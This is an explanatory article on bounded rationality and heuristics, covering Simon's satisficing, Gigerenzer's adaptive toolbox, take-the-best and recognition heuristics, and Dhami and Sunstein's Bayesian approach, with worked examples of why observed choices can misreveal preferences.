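# Bounded rationality, heuristics and what people's choices reveal about their preferences

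## Why choices are an imperfect guide to preferences

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited time, information and computing power, such as anyone renting a flat, picking a pension plan or playing chess. People often cope with these limits by using heuristics, decision rules that ignore part of the available information. Psychologists and economists have studied such rules since the 1950s and still disagree about whether to count them as errors. Their disagreement bears on how much an observer can learn about what a person wants by watching what she does.

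Economists infer preferences from choices to estimate how much buyers value a product. Policymakers do so to judge whether a reform has left people better off, and AI developers do so when they train a system on human choices. All of them usually assume that people choose, at least roughly, what they prefer. If people choose without comparing all the options, this assumption may lead them to infer the wrong preferences.

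### Preference, utility and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". That is, it belongs to a particular agent and ranks one thing against another. A person can want both tea and coffee, but her preference is about which she ranks higher.

Economists commonly assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent any preferences that meet these two conditions. It gives each option a number such that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Only the order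 of the numbers matters, so utilities of 9, 7 and 6 describe the same ranking as 900, 2 and 1.

An observer needs more than a ranking to give meaning to the gaps between utilities. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences among lotteries to do this. Suppose a woman likes flat A best and flat C least, and is indifferent between having flat B for certain and a lottery with one chance in three of A and two in three of C. Then B lies a third of the way up from C to A. Utilities of 9, 7 and 6 for A, B and C fit this preference, but 900, 2 and 1 do not, even though they give the same ranking.

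Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this accurately, and recommended that social scientists keep to rankings. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, complaining that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposing to build the theory of demand on what consumers choose.

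Samuelson's proposal became the theory of revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what she chose to what she could have chosen instead. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) give the standard version in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper buys a basket of goods x at prices p when another basket y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y), she reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to exclude longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x.

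Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967. He proved that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some utility function exactly when it meets a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's condition. Under this relaxed condition, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then x did not cost less than y on the day the shopper bought y. Economists can use the theorem to test actual purchases, but passing the test shows only that a shopper behaved as if she were maximising some utility function. She may have chosen her purchases in another way, and the function that fits them may not describe what she values.

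How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Many economists take the behaviourist view that preferences merely describe patterns of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that "standard economics does not address mental processes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so what people choose can differ from what they prefer. Samuelson was less of a behaviourist than his reputation suggests. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a theory based on utility as a ranking.

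On the behaviourist view, a preference is just a pattern of choices, so a choice cannot misrepresent it. The encyclopedia gives an example of why many people want a richer notion of preference. A dinner guest, Erna, politely leaves the last apple in the bowl and goes without. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Adding an orange appears to reverse her ranking of the apple and nothing, though she likes apples as much as before. An economist can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But to know that he should, he has to know how Erna sees the situation, and he cannot learn that from the fruit she takes.

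### Simon and satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that people facing complicated choices compare their options in the way economic theory requires. The textbook "economic man" knows his options and their consequences, has a stable and complete ranking, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player in the middle game allow roughly 10^24 legal sequences. When Simon searched two positions for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

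Simon replaced the fine scale of utilities with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by an aspiration level. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller may well prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon noted that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

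An aspiration level can itself be the product of optimisation. In an appendix, Simon showed that a seller's best acceptance price on any day equals what he can expect to receive if he refuses that day and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, and must sell by Friday. On Friday he must take whatever is offered, which averages $15,000, so on Thursday he should refuse anything less. Following this policy from Thursday gives him $17,500 on average, which is therefore Wednesday's threshold. This calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought that a seller who does not know them starts with a high price and adjusts it as he watches the offers, until he receives one he accepts.

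Simon named this kind of choice satisficing in a sequel of 1956. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce his basic model to three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level and go on searching.

Reinhard Selten later developed a separate theory of how people adjust their aspirations. The phrase "bounded rationality" came slightly after satisficing. Simon first used it in 1957, in the book *Models of Man*, as Competition Policy International noted when it reprinted the 1955 paper.

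Satisficing makes it hard to infer preferences from choices for two reasons. First, the choice can depend on the order in which a person examines the options. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move would also mate. Simon conceded that it would be very hard to predict which mating move the player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine moves. Second, a person may hold several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs may want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and have no rate at which she would trade one for another. She can still choose a job that meets all three, but she may have no complete ranking of jobs, in which case no single utility function represents her preferences.

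### Three meanings of bounded rationality

Simon explained what he rejected more clearly than what should replace it, and later researchers proposed different replacements. *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) distinguishes three uses of his phrase "bounded rationality".

Many economists use "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints, an approach that goes back to George Stigler's 1961 work on the cost of information. On this view, a person buying a used car stops looking when the expected cost of further search exceeds the expected benefit. She still optimises, but includes search costs in the calculation. Todd and Gigerenzer object that this makes her task harder, because she must foresee what further search would turn up, what it would cost and what she would forgo meanwhile. Simon also objected to treating his idea as optimisation under constraints.

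Many psychologists and behavioural economists use "bounded rationality" to mean error. On this view, limits on memory and attention produce biases, or systematic departures from a norm of rationality, and researchers study the limits by cataloguing the biases. Simon's early writing partly supports this use, but Todd and Gigerenzer object that it keeps as its norm the optimisation theories Simon opposed.

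They favour a third use of the term "bounded rationality", to mean a fit between mind and environment. Simon compared the two to the blades of a pair of scissors, and on this view an observer who studies only one will misjudge how well they work together. Their main example is overconfidence. People answering quiz questions tend to be more confident than their accuracy warrants. Gigerenzer and two colleagues reported in 1991 that this bias disappeared when they sampled the questions at random from an environment instead of selecting them. A later review of more than a hundred studies supported their finding. For this bias at least, part of the apparent defect came from how experimenters chose the questions.

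Each use of "bounded rationality" suggests a different reading of the same behaviour. Suppose a woman rents the first flat that meets her standard. If she is optimising under constraints, her decision to stop shows that she did not expect another viewing to be worth the time and effort. If she is making an error, a better flat may have been available, and her choice understates how much she would have liked it. If her rule suits a market where good flats go within hours, she has chosen sensibly, but her choice still does not show whether she prefers her flat to those she never saw.

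### One behaviour, many explanations

Behaviour depends on preferences, beliefs and the decision procedure, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a woman takes flat A although she would prefer flat C. She may wrongly believe that C has already been let, or she may have stopped looking before she reached it. In either case, she makes the same choice as a woman who likes A best.

In a 1959 passage quoted by Artinger and colleagues, Simon wrote that to predict how an organism will behave in a complex and changing environment, "it is not enough to know its goals". One must also know how it adapts. By the same reasoning, inferring an organism's goals from its behaviour requires knowing the procedure it uses to choose.

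In 2016, Artinger and Gigerenzer studied pricing in the German used-car market. An equilibrium model with optimising sellers fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, yet nearly all the dealers were following a simple aspiration rule. They set a high price, held it for a fixed time, cut it by a set margin, and repeated this until the car sold. Two almost identical cars on one forecourt could therefore have different price tags because one had been there longer. An observer who took the tags for the dealer's valuations would have wrongly inferred that he preferred one car to the other.

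Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. That standard may be good enough for forecasting average car prices. It is a poor defence of unrealistic assumptions when the aim is to find out what somebody wants, because the utilities are then the result itself rather than a means of predicting something else.

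Researchers can sometimes identify how people made a choice if they record more than the final choice. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin did so in a 2011 experiment. Participants worked out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers, and indicated at every moment which option they favoured. They moved from lower-valued to higher-valued options and stopped once they found one above a certain level, as a satisficer would. The result is good evidence that people satisfice in tasks like this. It is less useful to an observer in the field, because the experimenters knew the value of every option in advance, and that value is what the observer is trying to discover.

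### The Boltzmann model and the flat-hunter

Observers who infer preferences from choices know that people slip, and commonly allow for it by treating choice as partly random. The Boltzmann choice model, which economists know as the logit model, does so by making the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over every option b available to the person, including a. The number β, zero or greater, sets how closely choice follows utility. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, the probability that she takes the best option approaches one. When β is positive, the odds of her choosing a over b are exp(β(u(a) − u(b))), so she often picks an option slightly worse than the best but seldom one that is much worse. With a utility gap of 2, the odds in favour of the better option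 are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5, 7.4 to 1 at β = 1 and 55 to 1 at β = 2.

The formula depends on the gaps between utilities, so a ranking alone is not enough to apply it. It also has no term for the order in which the person encounters her options.

Suppose a woman has arranged to view flats A, B and C in that order, and takes A. An observer initially considers two hypotheses about her utilities equally likely, and assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1. In fact she satisfices by taking the first flat worth at least 5 to her.

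| | Utilities of A, B, C | Probability of A, Boltzmann model | Probability of A, her actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 9, 7, 6 | 84% | 100% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 6, 7, 9 | 4.2% | 100% |

The observer divides 84 by 4.2 and concludes that the odds are about 20 to 1 for hypothesis 1. The exact odds are exp(9 − 6), because both hypotheses use the same three numbers and the sums in the denominators cancel. If she makes the same choice in three such searches, he multiplies the odds together and gets exp(9), or about 8,100 to 1. The true odds are still 1 to 1, because Flat A meets her standard under both hypotheses and she would have taken it either way.

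Assuming that she is more careless does not solve his problem. With β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of only 1.35 per choice, but after thirty choices they again reach 8,100 to 1. Estimating β from the data does not help either. On hypothesis 2 flat A is the worst of the three, so the probability that she chooses it is at most one third for any permitted value of β, while on hypothesis 1 a large β makes that choice almost certain. Three choices of flat A then favour hypothesis 1 by as much as 27 to 1.

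The size of the mistake depends on her standard. If she insisted on a flat worth at least 8, then under hypothesis 2 she would reject A and B and take C, so her taking A would rule that hypothesis out. A satisficer's choices therefore give information about which options meet her standard. To use it, the observer has to know or estimate her decision rule as well as her utilities, and some researchers try to infer the two together.

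A different viewing order would expose the Boltzmann observer's error. If the woman had seen C first, she would have taken it, and he would have found odds of 20 to 1 for hypothesis 2. But if the agent always shows her the flats in the same order, each further search multiplies his odds by 20, and he becomes more confident in a ranking he has no evidence for.

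## The adaptive toolbox: heuristics as tools fitted to environments

The woman who rents the first acceptable flat is using one decision rule among many. In the collection *Bounded Rationality* (2002, first published in 2001), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten call the whole stock of such rules the "adaptive toolbox". These rules do not require finding the best option, and most do not use probabilities or utilities. The book's contributors distinguish bounded rationality from both optimisation under constraints and the study of errors.

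The case for such rules begins with the difference between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she knows every possible outcome and its probability, and so can calculate what each bet is worth. Someone looking for a spouse faces uncertainty, because she cannot list all the outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) argue in *Heuristics* that probability theory is the best tool under risk, but that people need heuristics under uncertainty. They note that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book laid the foundations of modern expected utility theory, considered even planning a picnic to be outside the theory's scope.

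Optimisation can also be infeasible because it takes too much computing. Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* gives the computer games Tetris and Minesweeper as examples. Their rules are simple and complete, yet neither a person nor a machine can work out the best way to play.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that a rule that ignores information can give more accurate answers than a rule that uses all of it, even when information is free and thinking takes no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. Psychologists had long accepted that heuristics save effort, but assumed that they give somewhat worse answers. If Gigerenzer and Brighton are right, someone who ignores half of what she knows about her options may be neither lazy nor mistaken.

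### Search, stop, decide

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, want a model of a heuristic to be precise enough to run as a computer program. They build each heuristic from three parts:

- a search rule, which sets where to look and in what order
- a stopping rule, which ends the search
- a decision rule, which turns whatever the search has found into an answer

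The flat-hunter looks at flats in the order the agent shows them, stops at the first one that meets her standard, and takes it.

Changing one part of a heuristic produces a new one. A red deer stag that wants to take over a rival's harem first compares roars with him, then walks alongside him, and then butts heads. He considers the cues one at a time, in the order they become available, because in a forest he can hear a rival before he can see him. A person facing an unfamiliar task may not know which cues to trust, so she can change the stopping rule and keep looking until two cues favour the same option.

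A precisely defined heuristic can also be refuted. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that many psychologists explain judgments with one-word labels such as "representativeness", the tendency to judge by similarity. Researchers have used this label to explain both why roulette players expect black after a run of reds and why basketball fans expect another hit after a run of hits. The label therefore doesn't predict whether people will expect a run to end or continue.

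### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person who uses it knows some yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each city. She goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that only one of the cities has, and infers that this city is larger. The validity of a cue is its success rate in the comparisons where it points to one city over the other:

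validity = right / (right + wrong)

Suppose she has compared many German cities before, with the results below, and now has to judge between Dortmund and Magdeburg. The counts are invented, and the football facts are for the 2024–25 season.

| Cue | Right | Wrong | Validity | Dortmund | Magdeburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | no | no |
| Team in the top football division | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | yes | no |
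| State capital | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | yes | yes |

Neither city is the national capital, so she moves on to football. Dortmund has a team in the top division and Magdeburg does not, so she stops and answers Dortmund. She is right, since Dortmund has more than twice as many inhabitants. She never considers that Magdeburg is a state capital. Psychologists call a rule like this noncompensatory, because no number of later cues in Magdeburg's favour could have changed her answer.

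A person who tallies gives all the cues equal weight and picks the city with more of them. Here each city has two, so she has to guess. The two rules can also give opposite answers. In the same season Wolfsburg had a team in the top division and Dresden did not, so take-the-best favours Wolfsburg, although Dresden is about four times as large. Tallying favours Dresden because it is a state capital with a university, and Wolfsburg has neither of those cues.

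### A tree with three questions

Doctors who admit a heart-attack patient must decide whether to treat him as high risk or low risk. They could combine all the measurements that a hospital takes. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues instead designed a tree with at most three questions, which Todd and Gigerenzer use as their opening example:

1. Has the patient's systolic blood pressure fallen below 91 in the first 24 hours? If so, he is at high risk.
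2. If not, is he older than 62.5? If he is not, he is at low risk.
3. If he is, does he have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat? If so, he is at high risk, and otherwise at low risk.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the search. It ignores how far a patient is from a cut-off. A man of 62 with a fast heartbeat and a blood pressure of 92 counts as low risk, though a small change in either his age or his blood pressure would make him high risk.

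According to Todd and Gigerenzer, the tree nevertheless classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. They add that an easy-to-use tree can take a lot of computing to build. Breiman's team had to find the three questions and the cut-offs before a doctor could answer them without a calculator. Take-the-best also needs computing beforehand, though less, because somebody has to work out the cue validities. Dieckmann (2005) found in simulations that simpler methods, such as keeping a running tally for each cue or swapping neighbouring cues, still produce reasonably accurate cue orders.

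### The recognition heuristic

Neth and Gigerenzer report that when researchers asked people whether Detroit or Milwaukee is the larger city, about 60% of US respondents correctly chose Detroit, compared with 80 to 90% of those from Britain or Germany. Many of the Europeans had heard of Detroit but not of Milwaukee. They could therefore use the recognition heuristic: if you recognise only one of two things, infer that it scores higher.

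Simple counting shows how knowing less can help. Suppose there are N cities, of which a person recognises n, and somebody asks her about every possible pair. She recognises exactly one city in n(N − n) pairs, both cities in n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and neither in (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs. When she recognises one, she uses the heuristic and is right with probability α, the recognition validity. When she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity. When she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. Her expected number of correct answers is therefore

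α·n(N − n) + β·n(n − 1)/2 + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1)/2

Dividing by the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, gives her accuracy. For 100 cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the results are as follows.

| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with both | Pairs with neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 50% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1,770 | 780 | 68.1% |
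| 80 | 1,600 | 3,160 | 190 | 66.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 60% |

Accuracy rises until she recognises 60 cities, and then falls. If she recognised all 100 and then forgot one, she could use recognition instead of knowledge in the 99 pairs that include the forgotten city. Recognition is right 80% of the time (α) and knowledge 60% (β), so she would gain about 20 correct answers out of 4,950. The gain depends only on α being greater than β, the condition Neth and Gigerenzer give for a less-is-more effect.

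The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same as she learns more names. If learning about a city also teaches her useful facts, β will rise and the effect may disappear. The heuristic also depends on why people have heard of things. Recognition is a good guide to the population of Swiss cities, with a validity of 0.86, because people talk about large cities more than small ones. Its validity is hardly better than chance, at 0.51, for judging how far those cities are from Interlaken.

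Sport offers a test outside the laboratory, because newspapers write about players who win, so successful players tend to be more widely recognised. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe a study of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003. Researchers asked tennis novices which players they had heard of, and predicted that the player recognised by more of them would win each match. These predictions were right in 72% of matches, compared with 69% for predictions based on the tournament experts' ratings.

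A men's singles tournament has 127 matches, so a gap of three percentage points is at most about four matches. This gap is better evidence that collective recognition can match expert ratings than that it can beat them. A second study, at Wimbledon in 2005, supports this reading, since recognition again did at least as well as the experts' seedings and the official world rankings. In both studies, the forecast also drew on a whole group's memories, which can include much more information than any one novice has.

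### Twenty contests in prediction

Researchers have compared take-the-best and tallying with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit known data. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others reported that equal weights, which tallying uses, often predict about as well as regression weights. Distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him this was impossible. The original comparisons had a small flaw, because the researchers tested regression, but not tallying, on new data.

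Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They assembled 20 sets of real data from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The task was always to say which of two things scored higher, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues such as writing scores. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages in their 2000 article:

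| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while that of the heuristics fell by four. Gigerenzer had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate than regression. He and his colleagues asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result. The theorists typically guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression, and none guessed that it would do better.

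Minimalist works like take-the-best except that it picks cues in random order. It was still right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Much of take-the-best's success therefore comes from knowing whether each cue signals a higher or lower value, and the order of the cues adds about six percentage points.

The significance of beating regression depends on how good the regression method was. The comparison left out ridge regression, which makes regression more reliable by shrinking its weights towards zero. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that this often improves prediction. The results show that ordinary regression handled the extra information badly, but a method that used all the cues more cautiously might have kept its advantage.

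### Why ignoring information can help

Regression lost accuracy on new data because it had overfitted the old data, treating accidents of the sample as if they were lasting patterns. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the problem with a standard result from statistics:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

"Error" here means the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If the same method is used many times, each time with a different sample of the same size, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how widely its predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Bias in this sense is a property of a method and has no direct connection with the psychologist's idea of bias as a lapse of rationality.

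Suppose a newcomer wants to predict the rent of the next flat she will see in a district. Rents there average £1,000, with a standard deviation of £100, but she does not know this. She could use the average rent of the flats she has already seen there. This method has no bias, and its variance is 10,000 divided by the number of flats. Or she could ignore those flats and use the published average for the whole city, £1,050. This method has a squared bias of 2,500 and no variance. Noise adds 10,000 to the expected squared error of both methods.

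| Flats seen in the district | Error from the district average, without noise | Error from the city average, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 500 | 2,500 |

After two viewings, a renter does better to ignore what she has seen, even though the information is relevant and free, but after twenty she should use it. If rents varied more, she would need more viewings before using the information improved her decision.

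Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with temperatures. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree four, gave the best predictions for other days. They then invented a place whose temperatures followed a curve of degree three, with noise added. Curves of degree two predicted these temperatures better than curves of degree ten, even though only the latter could match the true pattern.

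### Tests against machine-learning methods

Regression assumes that cues add up, so more flexible methods might do better. In 2003 Nick Chater and three colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with a small neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two methods that classify a new case by its similarity to stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the training data covered no more than 40% of the cities. With more data, the other methods did better.

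However, Chater's team had tested the methods on all the cities, including those in the training data. This favoured methods that overfit, especially when the training data covered most of the cities. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 but tested the methods only on new cities, and take-the-best predicted better than every rival at every sample size. He then analysed 20 data sets and found the same pattern in most of them.

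Brighton's results also suggest that take-the-best was more accurate than the machine-learning methods because it ignores overlap between cues. It ranks each cue by its validity across all pairs. Brighton tried a variant that accounts for overlap by choosing the second cue by its validity among only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and choosing later cues in the same way. The variant's accuracy fell to about the level of the machine-learning methods. It estimates the validity of each further cue from fewer pairs, so the cue's rank depends more on chance.

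The competing methods in these studies date from the 1960s to the early 1990s. They do not include random forests, boosted trees or deep neural networks, which practitioners now use and have their own ways of limiting variance. The tests therefore show that a one-reason rule can compete with flexible methods when data are scarce, but not that it would beat today's best methods.

### Splitting money equally

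The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how an investor can get the highest return for a given level of risk. He divided his own retirement savings equally among the funds on offer. Gigerenzer calls this the 1/N rule.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the rule with 14 methods of optimising a portfolio, including Markowitz's, on seven investment problems. One problem was to divide money among portfolios of ten American industries. Each optimising method used ten years of past returns to choose an allocation for the next month. The researchers moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the procedure until the data ran out.

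The 1/N rule ranked first of the 15 methods on certainty-equivalent return, the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one. It ranked second on turnover, the amount of trading a method requires, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. None of the other 14 methods earned consistently better returns.

The size of the estimation problem explains much of this. Markowitz's method needs an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair. That makes 65 numbers for ten assets and 1,325 for 50, all estimated from 120 months of data. The 1/N rule needs no estimates. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that with 50 assets, the optimising methods would need about 500 years of data to outperform the 1/N rule. If an investor knew the true figures, Markowitz's method would be the best by definition, so its failure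 comes entirely from having to estimate them.

### Matching the tool to the environment

None of these results shows that simple rules are better in general. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the environment in which a person uses it. They distinguish the descriptive study of which heuristics are in people's toolbox from the prescriptive study of ecological rationality, which covers where each heuristic works.

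| Heuristic | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | a few cues matter much more than the rest; cues overlap; data are scarce | cues matter about equally and each adds something new |
| Tallying | cues matter about equally | one cue matters much more than the others |
| Recognition | people hear more about things that score high | fame has nothing to do with the question |
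| 1/N | returns are hard to predict; there are many assets and little data | a long and stable record allows good estimates |
| Satisficing | good options disappear quickly | options remain available and are easy to compare |

Take-the-best stops at the first useful cue, but in some environments it gives the same answers as a linear rule that weighs every cue. Suppose the linear rule gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first, and the last two can never outweigh the second. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that the two rules always agree when each weight is larger than the sum of those after it and the validities put the cues in the same order.

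The theorem does not establish how well take-the-best predicts, because a person also has to learn the order of the cues from experience. Gigerenzer and Brighton created an artificial environment where the cues fell off steeply in importance and did not overlap. Take-the-best did worse there than the variant that allows for overlap, but it did better in a second environment where the cues overlapped heavily. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and almost all of the difference in performance came from variance. Their slogan that biased minds make better inferences therefore fits some of their examples, such as the temperature curves, better than it fits their main heuristic.

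People also need a way to choose a heuristic that fits the environment. What they remember partly determines the choice. Gigerenzer and Brighton imagine a visitor to Wimbledon who has to bet on Andy Roddick or Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can rely on recognition and bet on him. If she knows both names and nothing else, she can pick the one that comes to mind faster. If she knows facts about both, she can use take-the-best, and if she has heard of neither, she can copy what most other people bet. People can also learn from feedback which heuristics have worked, just as they learn which actions have.

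These mechanisms do not explain how people recognise which kind of environment they are in, and Todd and Gigerenzer concede in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that this is an open question. It matters for the theory's predictions because an observer who knows the toolbox but not how people select from it can often find some heuristic that fits a choice after the fact.

### From predictions to preferences

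Researchers can count how often a heuristic is right about city populations or tennis results, but they can judge a choice between two flats only against the preferences of the person choosing. Tests of accuracy therefore support the toolbox mainly as an account of how people form beliefs. Extending it to preferences requires heuristics for choosing among things a person values.

In *What is Bounded Rationality?*, a paper for the workshop that led to the 2001 collection, Selten (1999) emphasized aspiration adaptation theory, which he and Heinz Sauermann had published in German in 1962. The theory describes someone who sets a separate aspiration level for each of several goals and moves the levels up or down in fixed steps. An order of urgency determines which level she tries to raise first, and another rule determines which she lowers when she cannot meet them all.

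Suppose the owner of a firm cares about profit and market share, and has three possible policies:

| Policy | Profit | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| A | €70,000 | 14% |
| B | €60,000 | 18% |
| C | €40,000 | 22% |

She begins by asking for a profit of €50,000 and a share of 20%, which no policy provides. If her rule is to compromise on market share, she lowers that goal to 19% and then to 18%, where policy B becomes acceptable. She then tries to raise her most urgent goal, profit. B is still acceptable when she asks for €60,000, but no policy offers €70,000 with an 18% share. No policy offers €60,000 with a 19% share either, so she stops and chooses B.

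If she gives way on profit instead, she lowers her profit target to €40,000 and finds that policy C meets both targets. She cannot raise the profit target again, but she can raise her market share target to 22%, so she chooses C. The two procedures start from the same goals and aspirations but end in different choices. She never weighed €20,000 of profit against four points of market share, but an observer who assumes she has a utility function would infer from the choice of B that the profit is worth more to her, and from the choice of C that it is worth less.

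Selten designed the theory for decisions in which optimisation is impractical. In *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch created such a decision in the laboratory. Participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, knowing only roughly how the market worked. They could choose which short-term variables to control and what targets to set for them.

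Simpler rules can mislead an observer in the same way. An investor who follows the 1/N rule puts 80% of her money into shares when offered four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20% when offered one share fund and four bond funds. An observer who assumed she was optimising would conclude that she was bold in the first case and cautious in the second, although only the funds on offer had changed.

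Gigerenzer makes a similar argument about organ donation. When he wrote, 28% of Americans were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. In most of the United States a person becomes a donor only by registering, while in France everyone is a potential donor unless they opt out. He suggests that most people in both countries follow the same heuristic of doing nothing when there is a default. The gap would then reflect the law rather than a difference in generosity. The figures alone cannot prove this, since some French people may have stayed on the register because they approve of donation, and others because opting out takes effort. An observer therefore learns little about what people want by counting those who have left a default in place.

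## Dhami and Sunstein: heuristics as departures from Bayesian rationality

Researchers in the toolbox tradition judge a heuristic by how well it works in its environment. The economist Sanjit Dhami and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead start from the standard economic model and ask how people depart from it. Their textbook *Bounded Rationality* (2022) develops this approach at length, building on the article *Heuristics and Public Policy* (Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein, 2019). Dhami and Sunstein agree with Gigerenzer and Selten that people have a toolkit of heuristics, but they put more emphasis on describing the departures mathematically, and they defend policies that steer people's choices.

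### The Bayesian rationality approach

Dhami and Sunstein call the standard model the Bayesian rationality approach. Its three main clauses cover beliefs, risky choices and choices over time.

The first clause is Bayesian updating. A person assigns a probability to a hypothesis H, and when she sees evidence E she revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / [P(E | H)·P(H) + P(E | not H)·P(not H)]

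The second clause is expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose her utility for £x is √x. A coin flip that pays £225 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 15 = 7.5, and £100 for certain has a utility of 10, so she takes the £100 although the flip pays £112.50 on average. In this model, people are cautious about risk only because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

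The third clause is exponential discounting, which means she multiplies utility by the same factor δ for every period she has to wait. If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit one year away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a benefit two years away counts for 0.81. How she ranks two given rewards depends only on the gap between their dates, so she never wants to abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

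In *A legújabb keletű kutatás a korlátozott racionalitásról*, a Hungarian-language review of the book, Winter (2023) calls the Bayesian approach elegant and simple. He adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed the theory in the 1940s without drawing on evidence about how people behave.

### Repairing the model or replacing it

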